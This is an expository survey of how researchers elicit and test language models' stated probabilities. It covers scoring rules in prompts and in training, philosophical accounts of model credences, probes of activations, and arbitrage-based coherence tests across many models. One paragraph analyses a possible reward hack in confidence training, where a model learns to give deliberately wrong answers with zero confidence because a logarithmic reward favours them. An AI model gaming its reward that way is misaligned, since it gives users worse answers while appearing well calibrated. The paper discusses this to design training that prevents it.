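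All the students heard that an accurate report would give them the best chance of winning, but some groups were told more than others.

| Further information | False reports | False reports when the chance wasn't 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Chances of winning for any report | 41.5% | 52.8% |
| The same, with a calculator for the overall chance | 32.5% | 39.8% |
| A description of the payment rule without numbers | 24.5% | 27.8% |
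| None | 21.7% | 20.3% |

Seeing the payoffs made the reports much worse, and more of the false reports moved toward 50% than toward the nearer extreme. Moving toward 50% is tempting because it only slightly lowers the overall chance of winning and greatly improves the chance in the less likely case. If the chance of red is 80%, a student who reports 80% wins 96% of the time when the urn is red and 36% of the time when it is blue, or 84% overall. A student who reports 70% wins 91% and 51% of the time, or 83% overall.

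Risk aversion doesn't explain the false reports, since students' risk attitudes didn't predict them. Confusion about the two stages of chance seems to explain some of them, because the calculator helped. Another group of students chose among the pairs of winning chances without reporting a probability, and most still failed to pick the best pair. *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"* reanalysed the original data and confirmed the pull toward the center, but it wasn't an independent experiment.

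The bias can change a study's conclusions. Danz and colleagues repeated an earlier experiment on gender and competition, in which participants estimated their chance of coming first in a group of four. Women put their chance 15 percentage points lower than equally high-performing men did when participants had no payoff information, but the gap was only 4 points, and statistically indistinguishable from zero, when they had it.

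Rewards can still be useful. Danz and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which proper rules did better than improper ones and paid reports did better than unpaid ones. But *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*, a summary of a comparison by Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon, reports that the theoretical advantages of such methods don't always produce better data. A proof that a rule is proper applies only to agents that respond to the payoffs as the proof assumes.

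### Stated beliefs and play in games

Most experimenters don't know the right answer in advance, so they often judge a report by whether the person acts on it. In *Stated Beliefs and Play in Normal-Form Games*, Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker (2008) had people play 14 two-person games with three actions for each player and state how likely they thought their opponent was to choose each action. A player's best response is the action with the highest expected payoff, given those probabilities.

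In *Why Is Belief-Action Consistency so Low?* (Wolff and Folli, 2024), players chose the best action given their stated beliefs in 52% of games, or 59% when they stated their beliefs before acting. Random choice among the three actions would succeed a third of the time. The other studies listed in the paper found rates between 56% and 89%, with the highest in games that had only two actions, where random choice succeeds half the time.

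Players' stated beliefs showed deeper strategic thinking than their actions, so Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker think the players saw the games differently when stating beliefs than when choosing actions. In the working-paper version of *Stated Beliefs and Play in Normal-Form Games*, players seemed to pay more attention to the opponent's incentives when they were stating beliefs. The researchers still rejected the hypothesis that one set of beliefs explained both tasks when they used a statistical model that allowed for random errors.

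Wolff and Folli suggest instead that people have a range of possible probabilities in mind and draw a new one from it each time they need one. Someone might put a football team's chances at 60% when accepting a bet and at 33% on the way home, with no news in between. In their main experiment, participants picked one of four boxes and won 7 euros if a randomly chosen earlier participant had picked a different one. About 68% of the time, they picked a box that was best given their own stated beliefs. In a second experiment, participants had to state their probabilities again after seven seconds and often gave different ones.

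If Wolff and Folli are right, a single report and a single choice can conflict even when both come from the same underlying opinion, and averaging several reports should reduce the mismatch. Averaging wouldn't help much if the two tasks make people think about the game differently. Both explanations may be partly true, but either way a mismatch between report and action doesn't show that the reporter was insincere.

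Asking for a belief may also change what a person does next. Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker found mostly insignificant effects. Rutstrom and Wilcox, in *Stated beliefs versus inferred beliefs*, found that asking for beliefs changed play in a repeated game, but only in early rounds and only for players with strongly asymmetric payoffs. With a language model, an experimenter can easily avoid this problem by asking for the report and the choice in separate chats.

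### Rewards in a prompt and rewards in training

It is much less clear what would count as paying a language model. An experimenter can write in the prompt that a squared-error rule will determine the model's score, but the model receives nothing after it answers, and its parameters stay the same. The announcement can therefore affect the report only through what the model has already learned about responding to such text. In *Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) consider it hard to justify assuming that a model has any particular utility or to give it a credible incentive in a simulation.

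A developer can also use the score in training. In reinforcement learning, the model produces many outputs, a program scores each one, and training adjusts the parameters so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. This doesn't require the model to want a high score. The developer chooses what the procedure maximises, normally the average score, so the result doesn't depend on an unknown attitude to risk. If the score is proper, the best possible result of training is a model whose stated confidence matches how often its answers are correct.

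In *Rewarding Doubt*, Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025) trained a model to report its confidence, using the logarithmic score as the reward. They described the task as a betting game in which high confidence is a large bet. The model, an 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3, answered trivia questions and then rated its confidence from 0 to 10. Since the logarithm of zero is undefined, they replaced probabilities of 0 and 1 with values slightly inside that range. They also treated each answer as fixed while training the confidence rating, so that the reward couldn't affect which answers the model gave.

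Before this training, the model's calibration error was about 0.35. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy when answers are grouped by stated confidence. Bani-Harouni and colleagues report substantially better calibration after training, including on kinds of questions they hadn't used in it.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained the answer and the confidence together. Ordinary training of reasoning models gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong one, so a lucky guess earns as much as knowledge. They subtracted the squared error of the model's stated confidence from this reward. One might worry that the model would learn to give answers that were certain to be wrong and report zero confidence in them, since those reports would be perfectly accurate. But if an answer has a probability $p$ of being correct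 and the model reports $p$, the expected reward is

$$p - p(1-p) = p^2.$$

The expected reward increases with $p$, so the model maximizes it by giving the answer most likely to be correct. An answer with a 60% chance of being correct receives an average reward of 0.36, while a deliberately wrong answer receives 0.

The logarithmic score doesn't have this advantage. If it replaces the squared error, an answer with an even chance of being correct has an expected reward of $0.5 + \log 0.5$, or about −0.19, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence scores 0. With natural logarithms and equal weights on the two parts of the reward, the deliberately wrong answer has the higher expected reward whenever the best available answer has less than about a 65% chance of being correct. Damani and colleagues show that their guarantee extends to other proper scores only if those scores are bounded.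 Bani-Harouni and colleagues could use the logarithmic score because they held the answers fixed.

Damani and colleagues tested their method on Qwen2.5-7B, a model with about 7 billion parameters. They trained it on questions that required combining facts from several paragraphs, some of which they had removed. Ordinary training produced an accuracy of 63.0% and a calibration error of 0.37. Training with the added score produced an accuracy of 62.1% and a calibration error of 0.03. On six other sets of questions, the average calibration error was 0.40 before either kind of training, 0.46 after ordinary training and 0.21 after training with the added score.

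Much of the improvement therefore didn't carry over to new questions, although training with the added score still did much better than ordinary training. Both studies used small models, so they are weak evidence of how well the method would work on the largest ones. They also measured how well reported probabilities matched whether answers were correct, which doesn't show whether a model would use the same probabilities to choose between actions.

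### Announcing a scoring rule to a model

Yamin and colleagues tested the other kind of reward, one announced in the prompt, as part of a larger comparison of models' reports and decisions. They described patients to four models and asked for the probability of a medical condition. In one version of the prompt, they told the model that squared error would determine its score, and in another that absolute error would. In a third, they told it to use Bayesian reasoning, which means starting from how common the condition is and updating on the evidence.

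For each version, they calculated the typical (root-mean-square) difference between its reports and those under the standard prompt. For comparison, they measured how much the reports varied when they repeated the standard prompt. The table gives averages over four sets of medical questions.

| Model | Variation on repeating the standard prompt | Change with squared error | Change with absolute error | Change with Bayesian instruction |
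|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 0.110 | 0.108 | 0.107 | 0.138 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 0.089 | 0.070 | 0.063 | 0.141 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.091 | 0.095 | 0.096 | 0.203 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.097 | 0.218 | 0.217 | 0.266 |

For every model except Llama, announcing a score changed the reports about as much as repeating the question did. Yamin and colleagues treat this as a sign of consistency. A rational agent has the same credence in a patient's condition whatever task it faces, so its reports should agree across tasks, and these models' reports nearly agreed.

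But a rational agent that wanted a good score would report differently under the two rules. Under absolute error, it should report 1 when its credence is 0.7 and 0 when its credence is 0.2. For credences spread evenly between 0 and 1, this would produce a change of about 0.29 in the table. The change would be smaller for a model whose reports were already near 0 or 1, but the three consistent models' reports changed by only 0.06 to 0.11, which is within ordinary variation. Llama's reports changed much more, but they changed just as much under squared error, which gives an honest reporter no reason to change its reports.

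The results therefore suggest that the announced reward had little effect as an incentive. The models may have stable credences and report them regardless of the score, or they may have a habit of producing similar numbers for similar descriptions. The reports were equally similar when the announced rule favored exaggeration, so their similarity can't show that the announcement gave the models a reason to be honest. Announcing the proper rule also didn't make the reports much more accurate. Their typical distance from the true probabilities changed by less than 0.02 for every model and increased for two.

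The wording of the prompts makes the result harder to interpret. Both scoring prompts also told the model to give its "best probability estimate", and neither told it to minimise its expected error. A model that followed the instruction to give its best estimate would report its credence under either rule, even if it understood that absolute error rewards extreme reports.

A better test would follow the design of Danz and colleagues and tell the model the chance of the event. The prompt could state that a ball has a 70% chance of being red and tell the model to choose the report with the lowest expected absolute error, without asking for its best estimate. A model that can act on an announced score should report 1. If it still reports 0.7, announcing a proper score gives an experimenter no extra reason to trust its other reports.

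## Whether a language model has degrees of belief to measure

Bets and scoring rules can measure an agent's credence only if the agent has one. Experimenters usually assume that people have credences. Whether language models have them depends partly on what a credence is, and philosophers disagree about that.

### What a bet has to do with a credence

Suppose a model would pay up to 70 cents for a ticket worth one dollar if a certain bridge opened before 1900, and would sell the ticket for anything more than 70 cents. Does the model have a credence of 0.7 that the bridge opened before 1900?

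Behaviorists say that a language model has degrees of belief if it values money linearly and its other choices are consistent with its bets. In their view, a credence summarizes an agent's dispositions to choose. If the agent's choices satisfy axioms such as Savage's, some set of credences and utilities reproduces them, and having credences involves nothing more. The bets therefore define the credences, given the utilities. Both brains and computer programs can have credences in this sense, but a model whose choices are too inconsistent has none. This view also implies that no agent can have beliefs without preferences.

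Mentalists hold that credences are internal states that combine with utilities to cause choices and reports. On this view, a bet is only evidence of a credence, as a fever is evidence of an infection. A model could therefore bet consistently without having credences, or have them and still bet badly.

Interpretationists attribute beliefs to a system when doing so helps predict its behavior. Smolin and Wilder quote a version by the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman, on which a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if assuming that it is rational and has them predicts its actions well enough. This assumption has to work for the system's behavior as a whole, including what it says. No single bet therefore defines a credence, so a model can turn down a favorable bet and still have the credence that would have justified accepting it.

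### What researchers mean by a model's confidence

Keeling and Street separate three questions: what researchers mean when they call a model 75% confident, whether models have such credences, and whether current methods could detect them.

Researchers who attribute confidence to language models generally seem to mean it literally. They attribute confidence about matters such as who directed a film, so the word doesn't seem to be just shorthand for the probability of the next token. Many also say they want models to be honest about their own confidence, which suggests they mean more than an ability to produce usefully calibrated numbers. Some warn that a model could be calibrated merely by imitating a calibrated person, which assumes that the model has some confidence of its own.

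Keeling and Street, writing in 2024, also take these researchers to be mentalists, because they cited stated confidence and the frequency of answers rather than the consistent choices a behaviorist would cite. Later tests of betting and abstention give behaviorists more evidence to consider.

Keeling and Street find the evidence inconclusive on whether language models have credences. They set aside what models report about themselves, because training teaches a model to imitate human writing, including what people write about how sure they are. A more promising argument starts from what models can do, such as finding their way around a simulated place with commands like "move left" and then describing the layout. Degrees of confidence about the layout might explain this ability, but so might statistical patterns in language.

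Researchers have also used a model's internal activity while it processes a sentence to predict, better than chance, whether the sentence is true. So the model contains information about truth, but the state that carries this information need not be a belief. Keeling and Street point out that desires would allow the same prediction if their strength happened to correlate with the truth of the sentences. Even a belief-like state might only mark sentences as true or false, without degrees of confidence.

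### Whether current methods could detect a credence

Suppose that models do have credences. Keeling and Street argue that the usual methods might still fail to find them.

They object to stated confidence because the system draws each report at random, so whether a single report matches the credence is partly luck. This is a good reason to collect many reports, but their frequencies depend on settings that the user chooses, such as the temperature, which makes likely tokens more or less dominant. A model that answers "yes" 80% of the time and "no" 20% of the time at a temperature of 1 will answer "yes" about 94% of the time at 0.5 and 67% at 2. Another common setting discards unlikely tokens before the draw, and a strict enough version would make every answer "yes". The model's parameters are the same in all these cases, so presumably its credence is too.

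Keeling and Street suggest using the temperature from training, typically 1, and discarding nothing. That removes the distortion, but they still see no established reason why the frequency of an answer should match a degree of belief.

Token probabilities avoid the random draw, but a researcher still has to convert probabilities of words into a credence in a proposition. Suppose the researcher asks a model whether Fincher directed *Fight Club* and gets the following next-token probabilities.

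| Next token | Probability |
|---|---|
| Yes | 0.50 |
| Sure | 0.10 |
| No | 0.20 |
| Probably | 0.12 |
| Irrelevant words | 0.08 |

Counting only "Yes" gives a credence of 0.50, but "Sure" is also an affirmative answer. Adding it gives 0.60, which is still too low because some of the remaining probability is on irrelevant words. Dividing the probability of the affirmative answers by that of all affirmative and negative answers gives 0.60/0.80, or 0.75. Keeling and Street reject this rule too, because it ignores "Probably", which also expresses an attitude to the claim. They see no obvious way to combine a probability of 0.12 for "Probably" with 0.50 for "Yes". The probabilities can also change when the researcher rewords the question, and no wording is obviously the right one.

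Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are language models rational?*, defend the rule that gives 0.75. They define a model's credence in $p$ as

$$cr(p) = \frac{as(p)}{as(p) + ds(p)},$$

where $as(p)$ is the total probability of all the ways of assenting when someone asks whether $p$ is the case, and $ds(p)$ is the total for all the ways of dissenting. They leave out answers that comment on the model's own certainty. Whether a model says "I am certain" only when its credence is high is something they want to test, so they don't want to build it into the definition of credence.

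This is a sensible reason, and the rule works well enough when hedged answers are rare. But if a model gave "Yes" a probability of 0.09, "No" 0.01 and "Probably" 0.90, the rule would set its credence at 0.9 using only the 10% of probability assigned to "Yes" and "No".

### Four standards for an internal belief

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, doubt that bets or scoring rules can reveal a model's beliefs. Even if an experimenter could pay a model, it is unclear whether the model would care about money. But the experimenter can read and change every number in the model's computation, which nobody can do with a person.

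They therefore propose looking for beliefs in the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. Researchers often use a probe, a separate program that they train to tell from the activations whether the sentence the model is processing is true or false. Herrmann and Levinstein give four standards for deciding whether such a probe has found something like a belief. A representation can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree.

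The standard of accuracy requires the representation to be mostly right about things the model should know, such as whether Paris is the capital of France. We attribute beliefs to a model to explain its success, and mostly false beliefs wouldn't explain it. But a probe can be accurate for the wrong reason. Herrmann and Levinstein earlier examined probes by Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell that did well on sentences without negations. When they added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on one set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. The probes had evidently detected something other than truth that coincided with it in the original sentences.

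Coherence requires the representation to respect logic and probability, and to give the same result for different descriptions of the same fact. A model that strongly believes the cup is to the right of the dog should believe just as strongly that the dog is to the left of the cup. Nobody knows whether the Milky Way has an even number of stars, but the model's credences in "even" and "odd" should add up to 1. Coherence alone doesn't identify a belief, because a representation of what is true in some imaginary world could also be coherent.

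A representation is uniform if the same method of reading it works across subjects. If a probe works for the sizes of numbers but fails for the locations of cities, the representation isn't uniform. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found that models sometimes represent truth differently even in closely related sentences, such as positive and negative statements about cities. Herrmann and Levinstein treat this as weak evidence against uniformity. They want uniformity mainly for practical reasons, since researchers need a method that works on questions whose answers they don't know. A model without uniform representations might still have beliefs in some sense, stored in a more piecemeal way.

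The remaining standard, use, requires that the model tend to rely on the representation when it produces an answer. Suppose someone wants to stay dry in the rain, and the model recommends an umbrella over a newspaper. A researcher then alters the activations so that "umbrellas help keep people dry" registers as false. If the model now recommends the newspaper, it was probably using that representation. The test is harder when the model's goal is unknown, because true beliefs are useful for both honesty and deception.

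Of these standards, use comes closest to what mentalists mean by a credence, because it concerns what causes the model's answers. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that models may contain nothing that meets the standards, and they think talk of a model's beliefs would then be much less helpful.

### A system trained to predict text

Skeptics object that a language model only predicts words, so its probabilities concern text rather than the world. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that the skeptics confuse what training rewards with how a model achieves it. Evolution selected humans for reproductive success, and they came to track the truth about many things because doing so helped them reproduce. A model might likewise track the truth because that helps it predict text.

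Hofweber and colleagues raise a version of the objection that this reply doesn't answer. They grant that a model may represent the world, but argue that a representation is a belief only if being false makes it defective. Someone who falsely believes they are the head chef at a French restaurant has made a mistake, but someone who only imagines it hasn't. If a model is trained only to predict text, a false representation that improves its predictions isn't defective, so on their account it isn't a belief.

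However, companies usually train chatbots further, using people's ratings of their answers. Hofweber and colleagues think that if those ratings reward truthfulness, truth can become part of what the model's internal states are for. They concede that raters can reward only what they believe to be true. If their argument is right, models trained only on ordinary text don't have beliefs, but the chatbots most people use may have them.

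### Roles, wording and a common source

A model can answer as a cautious doctor or a reckless gambler, and its probabilities may change with the role. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) shows how such differences can come from training. Suppose half of the training text comes from an author who asserts a claim and half from one who denies it. The first author writes formally 70% of the time, and the second writes casually 70% of the time. A perfect predictor would give the claim a probability of 0.7 in a formal context and 0.3 in a casual one. At those odds, a ticket that pays one dollar if the claim is true would cost 70 cents in the formal context and 30 cents in the casual one, so a bettor could buy at the lower price, sell at the higher, and gain 40 cents whether or not the claim is true.

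Style in the text is evidence of who is writing, so the predictor makes no error by using it. But a user's choice of style isn't evidence of whether the claim is true. More data wouldn't help, since the predictor is already perfect. The result covers only training to predict text, so it doesn't show how much of the problem remains after further training.

In *Revealed Rationality*, Isaiah Andrews proposes giving the model a fixed role for each batch of questions, such as a forecaster assessing the weather, and testing coherence only within that role. He doubts that a model's probabilities need to agree across roles. This seems reasonable, since an actor who plays an optimist one night and a pessimist the next has not contradicted himself. But Andrews still counts it as incoherence if the same forecaster gives 0.7 to a formal question and 0.3 to a casual version of it.

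Fixing the role makes coherence testable but leaves it unclear whether any credence belongs to the model or to the character it is playing. Smolin and Wilder consider a third possibility, that the credence belongs to the model together with the text of a particular conversation. They had two models reason about each case five separate times, and asked for a probability several times after each round of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers for a given case depended on which reasoning preceded them. The models' opinions were therefore partly specific to the conversation, although answers from one conversation still helped to predict answers in another.

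A more radical worry is that the answers to different prompts have no common source. Smolin and Wilder tested this with 16 prompts about each case. In one set of cases, they described a patient and asked for the probability of kidney disease, ratings of how likely it was, and decisions about testing under various payoffs. They assumed that all 16 answers about a patient depended on a single number, the model's degree of belief. They estimated that number from some answers and used it to predict the others.

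For the most capable models, the predictions ordered cases correctly about 80 to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Allowing two numbers per case instead of one did not detectably improve the predictions. For the best models, a single stated probability achieved over 90% of the above-chance predictive success of all the other answers together. Predictions for weaker models were much less accurate.

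For an interpretationist, these results are good evidence that the strongest models have credences, at least in simple decisions with two possible states of the world. A mentalist can reply that 16 separate habits, each responding to how ill the patient seems, would also produce answers that predict one another. The experiment with repeated reasoning partly answers this objection. Answers about the same case generally predicted each other better when they followed the same piece of reasoning, so the facts of the case can't be the whole explanation. But each answer could still depend separately on that written reasoning, without a single internal state that produces them all.

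### Credences that a model neither states nor acts on

Suppose someone claims that a model's credence in the bridge claim is 0.9, although the model outputs "50%" and would refuse every ticket priced above 50 cents. A behaviorist who knows that the model values money linearly will say that this person is wrong. Behaviorists can accept credences that a model has never stated or acted on, but only if the model would act on them when offered the right choice.

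An interpretationist can accept the 0.9 if it explains enough of what the model does elsewhere, for example if the model confidently dates other structures from the age of the bridge. An interpretationist would have no reason to attribute a credence that made no difference to the model's behavior, because it would predict nothing. The definition by Hofweber and colleagues applies only to what they call revealed belief, meaning belief that shows in answers to questions. They say the definition won't work for a model that has learned to lie.

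Mentalists can most easily accept that a model has a credence that doesn't show in its reports or bets, because other causes can stop an internal state from affecting them. Training a model to sound cautious and avoid gambling might do this. Herrmann and Levinstein's standard of use allows such exceptions, since it requires only that the model tend to use the representation. The standard excludes a representation that never affects the output, even if a probe can read it perfectly.

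## Tests of coherence in the probabilities language models state

A researcher can test whether a model's stated probabilities are coherent without deciding whether they express credences. In 2024 Jian-Qiao Zhu and Thomas Griffiths reported that probabilities from several families of models violated identities that hold for every probability distribution. Lukas Fluri, Daniel Paleka and Florian Tramèr had already found GPT-4 inconsistent on simple checks, such as whether its probabilities for an event and its negation add up to 1. They scored each kind of error on its own scale, so it was hard to say whether an error involving negation was worse than one involving conjunction. The Dutch-book theorem suggests using the amount a bettor could be certain of winning as a common scale. Andrews and Sarkar use this scale to compare 15 models.

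### The largest guaranteed profit

Their measure takes four steps:

1. Choose some events whose logical relations are clear from their definitions. Let $z$ be a stock's return tomorrow, divided by the standard deviation of its recent returns. Three possible events are that $z$ falls between −1 and 0, between 0 and 1, and between −1 and 1.
2. List the finest outcomes that these events can distinguish, called atoms. Here there are three: $z$ is in the lower interval, in the upper interval, or outside both.
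3. Ask the model for the probability of each event, and treat the answer as the price of a ticket that pays one unit if the event occurs.
4. Find the set of bets with the best worst-case result.

Write $p_i$ for the stated probability of event $i$ and $b_i$ for the number of tickets the bettor buys on it, with a negative number for tickets sold. Let $M_{ij}$ be 1 if event $i$ occurs in atom $j$ and 0 if it doesn't. The arbitrage profit is

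$$\max_{\sum_i |b_i| \le 1}\; \min_j \sum_i b_i\,(M_{ij} - p_i).$$

A computer can solve this exactly as a linear program, a problem in which the goal and the constraints are linear. The program maximises a number $t$ such that the bets earn at least $t in every atom. If the maximum is zero, the probabilities are coherent.

Because total bets are limited, this is a profit per unit staked, where the stake is the sum of the tickets' prizes rather than their prices. The woman waiting for a parcel lost 10 cents on three tickets with one-dollar prizes, so the arbitrage profit against her was 0.033 per unit staked.

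In an unusually incoherent case from the stock data, the stated probabilities were 0.4000 for the lower interval, 0.3833 for the upper one and 0.8167 for the two together. The parts add up to 0.7833, which is 0.0334 less than the whole. A bettor can buy a third of a ticket on each part for a total of 0.2611 and sell a third of a ticket on the whole for 0.2722. The payouts cancel wherever $z$ falls, and the bettor keeps about 0.011.

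### Why the profit is also a distance

The arbitrage profit also measures how far the stated probabilities are from being coherent. In the example, raising the probability of each part by about 0.011 and lowering that of the whole by the same amount closes the gap of 0.0334. Three smaller changes would not add up to enough to close it.

The same holds for any set of events. Suppose some coherent forecast $\pi$ differs from the stated probabilities by at most $\varepsilon$ on every event. Under $\pi$, a ticket on event $i$ has an average profit of $\pi_i - p_i$, which is between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$. The bettor's total stake is 1, so the bettor's average profit is at most $\varepsilon$. A guaranteed profit can't be larger than the average, so it is also at most $\varepsilon$.

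It remains to show that the bettor can guarantee as much as the smallest possible $\varepsilon$. Imagine a game in which the bettor chooses the bets and an opponent chooses a probability distribution over the atoms. If the opponent has to choose first, the bettor puts the whole stake on the event where the stated probability is furthest from the opponent's, and earns that difference on average. The opponent therefore chooses the distribution whose largest difference is smallest. By the minimax theorem of game theory, the bettor can do just as well in this game when choosing first. So the arbitrage profit equals

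$$\min_{\pi}\max_i |\pi_i - p_i|,$$

where $\pi$ ranges over the coherent forecasts. A profit of 0.011 means that some coherent forecast comes within 1.1 percentage points of every stated probability, and that none comes closer.

### Results for 15 models

Andrews and Sarkar used 100 stock-days from late 2025 (two stocks on each of 50 dates). They showed each model a stock's previous 60 daily returns without naming the company, and divided the next day's possible return into four ranges at −1, 0 and 1 standard deviations. These ranges can be combined into 14 events that are neither impossible nor certain. Each model gave a probability for each event in a separate session, so it could not see its other answers. Across all variants of the experiment, they collected 365,100 answers.

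The most coherent model was GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, with an average arbitrage profit of 0.0021. The profit was at least 0.001 on 48 of the 100 stock-days and at least 0.01 on six. Rounding to four decimal places can account for at most 0.00005 of the profit. The least coherent model was Mistral Small 3.2, with an average profit of 0.199. On an average stock-day, the closest coherent set of probabilities differed from its answers by about 20 percentage points on at least one event.

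The models differed much less in accuracy, with Brier scores between 0.197 and 0.216. This is partly because daily stock returns are hard to predict. If returns followed a bell curve, a forecaster who gave the bell-curve probabilities every day would expect a score of about 0.205, so greater skill can improve a model's score only slightly. Coherence separated the models more clearly. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in arbitrage profit excluded zero for 101 of the 105 pairs of models, compared with 32 pairs for the Brier score.

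More coherent models also tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Some models may have seen the actual returns in training, which would make the accuracy scores less reliable. This exposure would not make a model incoherent, since a model that remembered the outcome could give coherent probabilities of 0 and 1.

### Joint events, stray remarks and repeated questions

The remaining experiments used GPT-OSS-120B, which Andrews and Sarkar chose partly because early exploration suggested it was especially coherent. Questions that linked two stocks made it less coherent. Adding 16 events about both stocks, such as both returns falling below −1, raised the profit by 0.0024.

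Part of such a rise could come from asking more questions, since adding events can never reduce the best guaranteed profit. They therefore also compared sets of equal size. In the linked sets, four joint probabilities had to add up to the probability of a single event about one stock. In the dispersed sets, the joint events were spread out so that no such sum applied. The profit was higher for the linked sets, by 0.0010 for two stocks and 0.0021 for two days, so the logical connections had an effect beyond that of the number of questions.

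Telling the model how many of the 60 returns had fallen in each range made its answers more coherent. Telling it to calculate the share in each range itself, start from those shares and then use its judgment made the answers much less coherent, perhaps because it adjusted the shares differently in each session. Naming the company also reduced coherence slightly, and adding a news headline reduced it a lot.

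Irrelevant remarks in the prompt could increase incoherence tenfold. The largest increases came from notes in which the person requesting the forecast reported a gut feeling that "the probability is around 70%" or expressed optimism about the stock. Mentioning that the person had drunk coffee or that their phone battery was at 70% also had a significant effect. A remark about the stock could reasonably change a forecast, but it should then move the probabilities of an event and its negation in opposite directions, whereas pulling both toward 70% pushes their sum above 100%.

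Averaging up to five answers to the same question reduced incoherence only a little, because 95% of the answers were identical all five times. Most of this model's incoherence was therefore not random variation. Asking about an event and its negation together reduced the incoherence, but pairing events with no close logical connection increased it. When the model answered all 14 questions at once, the profit fell to about what rounding would produce.

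Andrews and Sarkar caution that these results cover only one kind of forecast. They varied the prompts for only one model, so the ranking of models might change with the way the questions are asked. They also asked GPT-OSS-120B about daily returns two, five and ten years ahead, and found profits of 0.007 to 0.008.

### What other tests add

In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) tested models on the kinds of questions people ask in prediction markets. They generated related questions from market questions and news articles, then checked whether the models' probabilities followed ten rules covering negation, paraphrase, conjunction, conditional probability and other relations.

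Their bettor replaces the model's probabilities with better ones, and its profit is the improvement in the logarithmic score. If a model gives 0.5 to an event and 0.6 to its negation, changing these to about 0.45 and 0.55 raises the total score by about 0.01 whether or not the event happens. They count a profit of 0.01 or more as a failed check. The sum of 0.89 and 0.01 also differs from 1 by 0.1, but correcting that pair raises the score by about 0.057. Andrews and Sarkar's measure gives 0.05 for both pairs. The logarithmic measure is better for rare events, where the difference between 1% and 11% matters a great deal.

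Across the models tested, Paleka and colleagues found that more consistent forecasters had better Brier scores, after leaving out those that did worse than answering 50% every time. The correlation was above 0.9 for some checks, such as those on conditional probabilities, but other checks were not very informative. These results suggest that a coherence test can help identify good forecasters years before the outcomes are known, at least among models of the kind they tested.

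Checking only selected rules can miss some incoherence. The forecaster who said "50%" to every claim about a three-horse race would pass every negation check, and any two horses' chances of winning would add up to 100%, which is possible. The error appears only when all three chances are added, giving 150%. Andrews and Sarkar's method would catch this because it considers all the events at once, but each unrelated event doubles the number of atoms. Dragonevskiy points out that checking full coherence is NP-complete for logically complex sets of claims, so no known method is fast in every large case.

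CoherenceBench applies similar tests to a model's confidence in its own answers. In *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) used the version called C1 to test Qwen-30B-A3B-Thinking. They had the model answer each factual question 16 times, grouped answers with the same meaning, and asked for its confidence in each distinct answer. At most one of these answers could be right, but the model was nearly certain of several, so its total confidence differed from 100% by an average of more than 500 percentage points.

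Such extreme confidence can look coherent on other tests, because near certainty in a conclusion fits with near certainty in every step that leads to it, so relying on a single check is risky. Measuring confidence by how often the 16 answers agreed gave a wider range of values. The harder question has two steps, such as where a film's director was born, and the easier one is the second step alone, such as where a named person was born. The 31% figure for lower confidence in the easier question also comes from the agreement measure, and from this one model.

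I think this figure overstates the incoherence. A model that wrongly believes a famous Frenchman directed the film can coherently be confident that the director was born in France and unsure where the real director, whom the second question names, was born. The rule holds only if the model knows who directed the film, but Matta and colleagues treat the link between the questions as guaranteed by the way the dataset was built. Estimates from 16 samples are also noisy, so two questions with equal underlying confidence will often come out in the wrong order.

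In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) examined which kinds of question lead to incoherent probabilities. They tested Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text, on 160 cases that each had exactly one of three possible labels. For each label, they asked whether it applied, whether it did not apply, and whether one of the other two applied. For comparison, they put the same questions to Qwen3.8-27B and measured its confidence in two ways.

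| Source of the probabilities | Average distance from 1 for a label and its negation | Pairs with "yes" to both | Pairs with "no" to both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.064 | 31 of 480 | 1 of 480 |
| Qwen, verbal confidence | 0.122 | 47 of 480 | 10 of 480 |
| Qwen, token probabilities | 0.293 | 4 of 480 | 196 of 480 |

Random variation between repeated requests would explain only about 0.013 of Jev's error. Jev mainly erred by giving single labels too much probability, so the probabilities of the three labels in a case added up to 1.14 on average. The negation test alone would have understated this problem because it includes only one label at a time.

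Qwen's results depended heavily on the readout. On the same questions, its token probabilities leaned toward "no" and its verbal confidence leaned toward "yes". A coherence score therefore applies to a model with a particular readout, and a poor score from one readout doesn't show that every other readout would be equally bad.

### Ways of making the probabilities coherent

Asking the related questions together is the simplest remedy, and it nearly eliminated GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence on the 14 stock events. But when Li and colleagues sent Jev all ten questions about a case in one request, its average negation error stayed at 0.064. Presumably the remedy works only if the model uses its other answers, or at least the other questions, when it works out each probability. The user also has to know in advance which questions are related.

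Another remedy replaces the model's answers with the nearest coherent set, without changing the model itself. If "nearest" means the smallest total squared change, this reduces the total squared error whatever happens, for the same geometric reason that Joyce's coherent credences are closer to the truth. But the guaranteed reduction can be tiny. In the stock example, the correction changes three probabilities by 0.011 each and reduces the sum of their squared errors by about 0.0004.

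A lower squared error does not always mean more correct answers. Suppose a model gives a true claim a probability of 0.6 in one format and 0.1 in another. Replacing both with their average, 0.35, reduces the total squared error from 0.97 to 0.845, but both answers are now below one half and count as wrong, whereas the 0.6 counted as right. Dragonevskiy found mixed effects on accuracy after correcting a small model's answers for coherence while keeping the largest change as small as possible. Accuracy rose from 52.7% to 61.2% on claims paired with their negations, but fell from 50.0% to 46.8% on claims asked in two formats.

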